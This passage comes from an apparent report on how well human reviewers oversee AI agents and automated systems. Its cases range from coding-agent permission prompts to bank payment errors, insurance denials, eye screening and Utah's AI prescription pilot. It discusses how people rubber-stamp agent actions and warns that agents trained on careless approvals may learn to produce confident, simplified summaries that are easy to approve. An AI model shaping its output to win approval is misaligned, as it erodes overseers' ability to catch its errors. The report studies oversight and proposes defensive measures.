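The cost of planting cases could be modest. At the students' ratio of one planted case to five real ones, a director who reviews 200 contracts a year would see another 40, which would cost $16,000 at $400 each. In the earlier example, each percentage point added to the catch rate saves $100 per contract, or $20,000 a year, so a one-point improvement would more than cover the cost.

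*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors worked no better than having two people screen each image. However, Becker and colleagues report mixed results from tests of whether using two people reduces the low-prevalence effect.

### Supervising an agent over many steps

In most of these experiments, people judged one answer at a time. An agent negotiating a contract, however, may search for suppliers, compare prices, exchange drafts and change its plan several times before it asks for approval. Its supervisor has to understand each step and remember how it relates to the earlier ones.

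Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers took shortcuts to save time, such as assuming that the agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. A procurement director could make the same mistake by approving a plan to "renew on existing terms" and not noticing that the agent accepted a new liability clause six steps later. To avoid this, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent show everything it changed after finishing each logical unit of work, and checking its summary against the raw log of its actions.

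Volume causes problems even when each item is simple. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and to discuss doubtful cases with colleagues. The researchers did not measure whether these approaches would help participants catch more errors.

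### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to do it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. They also pay less attention because they seldom have to intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more capable.

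They are also concerned that careless reviews could affect training, because developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired reviewers approve whatever looks fluent, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next reviewer even less careful.

The evidence for these claims is indirect, and Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential". Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It cites studies from several fields in which skills and vigilance declined with sustained use of automation, programmers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures how well the same contract reviewers caught errors before and after a year of supervising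 agents.

The experiments with radiologists and doctors don't fill this gap, because they tested people over a short period. Those participants accepted wrong advice without first losing any skill. Lost skill needs a different remedy from inattention. A break or a planted error may help an inattentive director, but only practice will help one who has forgotten how to read an indemnity clause.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents may change faster than people can adapt. This is plausible, but practice could still help someone who supervises the same kind of contract for years and learns which approvals turned out badly. In interviews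 after the European experiment, professionals complained that they didn't get this feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools and fuller explanations will solve the problem, but they note that reviewers rarely read every detail and that an explanation can itself mislead. The mixed results for explanations support them on this point. A better screen also cannot help a reviewer who is tired after six hours of approving requests.

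The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require. They also point out that developers often train these systems on human ratings, so careless ratings could make the systems worse.

Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and an end to targets that reward fast approval. These measures cost little compared with a large contract that goes wrong. For example, a director could review one contract a month from start to finish without the agent, then compare the result with the agent's version. Companies could also track reviewers' behaviour, but the researchers warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing more carefully.

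### Reviewers with legal duties

A participant in an experiment has little to lose. The bankers in the European study could gain or lose a few euros, while a compliance officer who closes the wrong alert might lose their job. That risk might make the officer more careful, but it could also make them more likely to follow the agent, because a decision that matches the recommendation is easier to defend. In the study's interviews, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that duties to an employer can override personal judgement.

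Working conditions also differ between these experiments and real reviews. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of doctors and language models have used written cases, where participants can't get information beyond what the case contains. A director who doubts a clause can phone the supplier or ask a lawyer, and may catch errors that someone with only the file would miss.

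A catch rate can only be measured when the right answer is known, and in some regulated work people can't agree on which answers are errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that built a system and the company that uses it may have different ideas of fairness. Naming the wrong supplier is clearly an error, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a $500,000 liability cap is acceptable.

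The experiment by Evans and colleagues, who slipped mammograms into a hospital's normal work, comes closest to testing trained staff with real duties. Although the radiologists were responsible for patients, they missed more cancers in the clinic than in the test session. A company that measures its reviewers in a training room, where they expect errors, may therefore overestimate how many errors they catch at their desks.

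## How reviewers behave at working approval screens

Many companies already log every approval, so they can study their reviewers during real work instead of in training. But nobody knows the right answer for most real cases, so a high approval rate may reflect good proposals or careless review.

### Programmers who supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The two numbers don't establish a trend, since neither post explains how the company counted.

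Anthropic infers that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If most are safe, careful reviewers might approve even more than 97% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they evidently do push back when the agent asks about something they have a view on. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the programmer caught an error, because they may prefer another method.

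The 97% also leaves out actions that users have set to run without approval. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A company that studies only its approval log could miss this, so it should also count how many actions that needed approval went ahead without a request.

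#### How many dangerous commands people stopped

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

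The testers weren't risking their own code, so a programmer with a real customer database might be more careful. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during a session, though those who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the rest.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused 6. If people behaved the same way when reviewing only what the check let through, they would catch about 5% of the dangerous commands they saw, instead of 13.6%. The director's review in the earlier contract example has to catch about 9% of bad contracts to cover its cost, so it would be worth keeping at 13.6% but not at 5%.

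#### What changes with experience

Users give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

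Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions catch the errors that approvals would have caught. Users gave missing information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they give missing information or a correction in about 3% of turns. People still using the tool after 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with.

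Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. Humans appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People may therefore supervise agents least where mistakes are hardest to foresee. However, an AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems. Nearly half of the actions involved software engineering and at most a few percent involved finance, so the figures are weak evidence of how bankers or insurers behave.

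Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. A programmer who approves a command usually wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it. A compliance officer can review someone else's work without a stake in finishing it, unless the bank rewards the officer for clearing the queue.

#### Browser warnings

Browser security warnings provide older evidence of how people respond when asked for a decision. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports responses to about 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify a secure connection, users clicked through 70% of warnings in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. In both browsers, they clicked through less than 25% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites.

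People don't inevitably dismiss warnings, and a warning's design may affect how often they do. Firefox saved a user's exception for a site by default, so users were less likely to see the same warning twice. But the two browsers also had different users, and many of the dismissed warnings were probably false alarms.

### The McKinsey figure on the cost of oversight

The claim that human oversight makes up 70–75% of a banking agent's variable running cost comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. The Business Times reported that McKinsey "found" this, which suggests a study. But McKinsey introduces its observations with "our experience so far suggests" and says only that tokens "frequently" account for 20–25% of the variable costs. The oversight figure is therefore a consulting firm's account of a typical case, not a measurement of one identified agent or an industry average.

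Oversight's share of the cost can mislead a company that treats it as a sign of waste. Suppose a customer request costs $1 to handle, with 72 cents going to oversight, 23 cents to tokens and 5 cents to other things. If the price of tokens halves, oversight rises to 81% of the cost even though review takes no more time.

McKinsey notes that business and risk experts often do this work, which helps explain the expense. Their time may still be worth paying for if they prevent large losses, which the cost share doesn't measure. A bank should compare the 72 cents with the average loss the experts prevent per request, as in the earlier formula.

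### Drug-safety alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have done more than most companies to check whether their staff were right to dismiss a warning. When a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, the prescribing software displays an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 such alerts and found that doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

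The averages hide a large difference between types of alert. Doctors overrode 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function and 77% of alerts about allergies, but the researchers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

Inappropriate overrides also appear to be riskier for patients than appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues (2018) judged that 82% of 2,448 overrides in intensive care were appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The researchers couldn't assign overrides at random, so differences in how sick the patients were may account for some of the gap.

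One remedy is to stop interrupting doctors with minor alerts. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. At one, every alert interrupted the doctor. The other sorted alerts by severity and showed the least serious ones without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of the alerts that interrupted them, compared with 10% at the first.

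Doctors using the sorted system also accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. But the software did not let them go ahead with those drug combinations, so the figure doesn't show that they read the alerts more carefully. They accepted 29% of moderate alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital, which is better evidence that people respond to warnings when they see fewer of them. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a doctor who accepts an alert may be giving up a drug the patient needs.

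### Cigna's denials in bulk

Doctors can be too quick to agree with software as well as too quick to override its alerts. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the US insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or procedure in each claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. When it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could deny the claim in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents ProPublica obtained.

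At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. A doctor may have studied a few files and signed the rest unread, but the average is too short for the doctors to have read most of them. The documents don't show how many denials were wrong. If the list of accepted tests is right in most cases, which it might be, the software would be too, with or without the doctor.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and sped up payment for common, low-cost tests. It also said nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. An unexpected bill does less harm than a missed diagnosis, but the patient may still have to pay it, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't consider anything specific to that patient.

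Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The dispute is partly about health plans that promised a decision by a medical director, and whether a director who signs off the software's result has made one.

### Three approvals for one mistaken payment

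The Cigna doctors apparently didn't look at the cases. In August 2020, three people did look at a payment by Citibank and still approved a mistake worth almost $900 million. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the entire principal, which wasn't due for another three years.

The bank's software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan and then diverted the principal to an internal account. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the user directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account and told the system to overwrite the default settlement instruction. But to keep the principal inside the bank, the user also had to select two lines labelled "FRONT" and "FUND". Neither label has an obvious connection to the principal.

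Citibank's procedure required one person to enter the payment, another to check it and a third to approve it. According to the trial court's findings, all three believed that the "PRINCIPAL" line was enough. The software then warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would have produced the same warning.

The extra approvals added almost no protection because all three people relied on the same belief about the screen. The bank had no automatic check that compared the outgoing payment with the interest due. The payment was more than 100 times too large, so even a crude limit would have stopped it, even if nobody understood what "FRONT" and "FUND" meant.

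Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 the trial court ruled for the lenders who kept the money, under a New York doctrine that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Mgmt., LP* (September 2022). Citibank won back the $504 million still in dispute, but only after two years of litigation.

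Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error", as reported in American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*, and pointed to manual processes that the bank needed to automate. Automation alone wouldn't have fixed this screen, because an agent filling in the same form would also have needed to know about the two extra lines, and an approver would have seen the same misleading display.

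### A pop-up with 711 warnings

A London trader in another part of Citigroup made a costly mistake on 2 May 2022 while trying to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA later fined the firm. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the error through an order screen and two pop-ups.

On the order screen, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

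The trader then checked the total in another field on the same screen. That field normally shows the number of units multiplied by the price, but its data feed was down, and the software used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the "soft" warnings at once, and chose the override without scrolling. The software was supposed to warn about the basket's total value, but because of the missing data, it showed only a message that the figure couldn't be found.

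The last pop-up did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, but the trader, who had already checked what looked like the right total and dismissed several hundred warnings, clicked "OK".

#### The automatic controls

Of the 711 alerts, 65 were "hard" blocks that a trader couldn't override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms. These blocks and later automatic checks stopped most of the basket.

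| Stage | Value of the orders |
| --- | --- |
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Every large reduction in the order before the final cancellation came from a control that needed no human judgement. London lacked a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added it 11 days after the error.

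London had a hard block on orders that were too large compared with a stock's normal trading volume, but it applied only to a different route. On the route this basket took, the same comparison produced only a soft warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time instead of following a trade through all of them. Both findings support the earlier advice to enforce a control on every route and then test each one by attempting the action.

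#### The people who were supposed to notice

Citigroup also had staff on the loop. The team that normally watched these trades was on scheduled leave and had handed the monitoring to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none. When share prices fell across Europe, its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why.

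Another team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. It emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the mistake 11 minutes after placing the order, by looking at a different system. That system should have shown a long position of about $1 billion, which would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. It revealed the error because it calculated the firm's position independently of the order screen.

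The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA listed the pop-up among the breaches because the firm had failed to reconsider a design that let traders dismiss warnings without reading them. Regulators can therefore penalise a bank for keeping a badly designed review screen, even if a person used it as instructed.

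Citigroup also had an earlier warning of the problem. In May 2018, an exchange rejected matching orders to buy and sell the same shares because both were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase and sent part of it again, but they didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system had listed the alerts without ranking them by value, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

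Both notices describe cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often the pop-up led other traders to stop and correct an order. They are better evidence of what a screen can fail to make clear than of how often reviewers fail.

### What to log

An approval log with a name and a time would have looked normal at Citibank in 2020 and at Cigna. In the Business Times article on oversight, Pan suggests that banks gather evidence on where intervention catches material problems, where it changes a proposed action and where it only adds delay. Four measures would provide most of this evidence, though a worrying result on any of them could have an innocent explanation that the company needs to rule out.

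| What to log | Possible sign of rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per case and documents opened | Ten seconds on a 40-page contract | The reviewer read an earlier draft |
| Changes and rejections, with reasons | None in several hundred cases | The agent is rarely wrong |
| Planted errors caught | Few caught, especially late in the day | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |
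| Later reversals | Auditors overturn many approved cases | New facts emerged after the approval |

The company should look at the spread of review times per case as well as the average. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on one contract and five seconds on each of the other 39 averages about 35 seconds, though no contract took close to that long. The log should also record how far the reviewer scrolled, since the Citigroup trader could have left the pop-up open for an hour without scrolling and still seen only 18 warnings. These records can prove that someone didn't read a document, but not that they did, because anyone can leave a page open.

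A correction to the contract's liability cap is better evidence of review than a corrected comma. The company should therefore record what reviewers change, have someone check a sample to see whether the changes were right, and report the results separately for each type of case. Doctors overrode the drug alerts about kidneys and allergies at almost the same rate, but a check of individual overrides showed that they were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts and usually right to override the allergy alerts.

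Planted errors come closest to measuring the catch rate, but small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a director catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. A director who misses all 20 could still have a true rate of 14%, enough to make the contract review worth its cost. It would take about 33 misses in a row to put the upper bound below the 9% needed to justify the review. The company should also spread the planted errors through the working day, because Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests and a test at nine in the morning would have missed that decline.

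**Later reversals** reveal mistakes that everyone missed at the time, but only in cases that someone reopens. If 5% of denied patients appeal and every appeal succeeds, the insurer reverses 5% of its denials, even if every denial was wrong. A company should therefore calculate the reversal rate from a random sample of completed cases and report successful appeals separately.

The company should also keep a copy of what each reviewer saw. The Citigroup trader checked the total and saw the expected number, but without the details of the failed data feed, an investigator might have blamed inattention. More vigilance training wouldn't have corrected the display.

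The Revlon payment could have passed most of these tests. Its three approvers may have spent a reasonable time on the form, and they had no reason to change an entry they all believed was right. A planted error would have been a better test. In a test copy of the software, the bank could have prepared a payment with only the "PRINCIPAL" line set and asked each approver separately how much money would leave the bank.

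## What happened where the human review was removed

Citibank's three approvers did almost nothing to make the Revlon payment safer, but they might have caught a different kind of mistake, so the case doesn't prove that the bank could have managed without them. Better evidence comes from organisations that removed a human check, or planned to, and counted the errors. These cases range from a carefully tested eye scanner to a welfare scheme that unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 Australians.

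### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually blind a patient. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is easiest to treat early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system to give a diagnostic result without a clinician's interpretation. An employee at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

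*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the kind of clinic that would use the system. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The developers locked the software before the trial began. Some of the authors came from the company that made it, but an outside reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the diagnoses used to check its results, working from wider and better photographs. The researchers could fully analyse 819 of the patients.

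| | Reading centre found more than mild disease | Reading centre found mild disease or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software detected it | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect it | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software detected 87.2% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were 85% and 82.5%. The software detected every patient with the most severe forms of the disease.

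Missing one in eight cases compares well with specialists' results. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is indirect. It still gave the FDA an estimate of how well people do the same job, which companies rarely have when they drop a review.

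The trial also showed that laboratory results can overstate how well software will perform in clinics. An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate in the trial partly to the clinics' less experienced photographers and to the reading centre's better images, which showed disease that the software's photographs did not.

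A specialist still sees everyone the software flags. Another 33 patients got no result because their photographs weren't good enough, and ten of them had the disease, so a clinic can't treat a missing result as a negative one. The software also looks for only one disease. The researchers estimated that about two of the 819 patients might have had glaucoma without getting a referral. A specialist examining the whole eye might have noticed it.

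The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Liability gives the manufacturer a reason to keep its software accurate. A clinic that bought it could do little about a faulty algorithm, because the manufacturer controls the software.

#### Evidence from use

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the system. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. It also cites a test of another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screenings in England, which found a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needed a referral. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026)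 reports that a third system has gone through three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Several of that paper's authors work for the system's maker.

These results are a good argument for removing the specialist's reading, especially for patients who would otherwise get no examination. They are weaker evidence of how many patients the software wrongly clears in daily use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. If the software misses a patient's disease, the patient goes home reassured, and nobody may look at those photographs again. A clinic would have to send a sample of its negative results to a specialist to find out how often this happens.

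### One mammogram reader instead of two

Sweden's MASAI trial removed only part of the human review of mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups, and AI scored the mammograms of one group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the trial can't show what would happen if nobody did.

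The researchers first checked for harm in a planned analysis of 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The final results were better than these.

| Final result | AI with one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
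| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most for safety because some are ones the readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, a difference that chance could explain. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the AI group did not have over 20% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of the additional cancers found at screening were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). These figures don't show whether fewer women will die.

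The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Dropping the second reader from every scan would have cut it by 50%, so the trial achieved most of the possible reduction while keeping two readers for the riskiest scans.

MASAI changed two things at once, since radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's findings while they read. The trial shows that one radiologist with this AI, plus a second when the score was high, did at least as well as two without it, but not that one unaided radiologist would. Other experiments found that radiologists often follow wrong suggestions, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the remaining reader is an independent check on the AI.

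The result also comes from one trial in one country with one AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a new programme would need to validate the AI locally. It concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Because a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, the question of who would be responsible if software alone missed a cancer did not arise.

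### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah planned to go further by letting an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, went live around the start of 2026 and costs patients $4. Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle or its label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. The system also checks a prescription database, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

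The conditions are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Human review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
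3. After that, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement counts the 250 patients across the whole list of medicines, although press accounts such as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe 250 reviews for each class. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug. Even if all 250 renewals were right, the rule of three would allow a true error rate of up to 1.2%. The agreement requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores for them.

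Doctronic's early evidence also came from a different task than renewing prescriptions. The company had compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Those patients had new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits a patient who may feel well.

#### What the system may not do

The AI can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as a strong opioid. It must pass a case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's situation falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

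These limits leave some serious medicines in the pilot. The original list included apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, alongside allergy tablets and vitamins. A missed drug interaction matters far more for apixaban and flecainide. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

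#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They also thought 31% of the cases the AI sent them didn't need a doctor.

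In 1,000 requests at those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and a doctor would hold back about 65 of them. Many of the 65 might have been safe, but these are the patients whose treatment would change without the doctor's review, and a 91% agreement rate makes them easy to overlook.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing an investigation by the Utah broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 requests up to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The 97% figure has not yet been independently confirmed, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results for the state.

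About three months after launch, the state policy office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status note that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to it. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone whose thyroid dose has become slightly wrong may feel tired for months and never connect it with a renewal. Doctronic's own analyses rated the reported disagreements between doctors and the AI no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also acknowledged that it lacked robust evidence of benefits and that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

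#### Criticism and legal status

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In April 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for the first phase but doesn't justify the later ones.

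The most damaging criticism comes from researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, who found nothing in the public materials to show that the AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The system can ask a patient whether her last blood test was normal, but she may not remember. The criticism is consistent with the five-month results, in which doctors wanted laboratory results for some of the renewals the AI had recommended.

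Doctronic's defenders can reply that many doctors don't look at these records either. The company argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state considered the same comparison in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examines whether to require access to patients' records. The point is reasonable, but the state would need to measure how often doctors' ordinary renewals are wrong to settle it.

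Responsibility is divided among many parties. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but according to Nonalgorithmic, the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises. It excused the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record for the patient, so a patient may have trouble getting evidence of a mistake.

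State and federal law don't ordinarily let an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening. Utah's waiver agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

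Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026 and seems to have learned from the criticism. In one of them, August AI will also renew prescriptions, starting with lower-risk drugs. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports clearer liability terms, better connections to patients' records and independent evaluation. Licensed prescribers will again review renewals before they are issued, and later move to checking them afterwards, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In another pilot, for acne treatments, a doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

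### Medicare claims that nobody reads

Insurers use the term straight-through processing for claims that pass automatic checks and get paid without anyone looking at them. Traditional Medicare, the part of the US health programme that pays doctors and hospitals directly, does this. Its contractors handle more than a billion claims a year and compare fewer than 1% with the patient's medical records. The software checks, for example, whether the patient is covered and whether the same bill has arrived twice.

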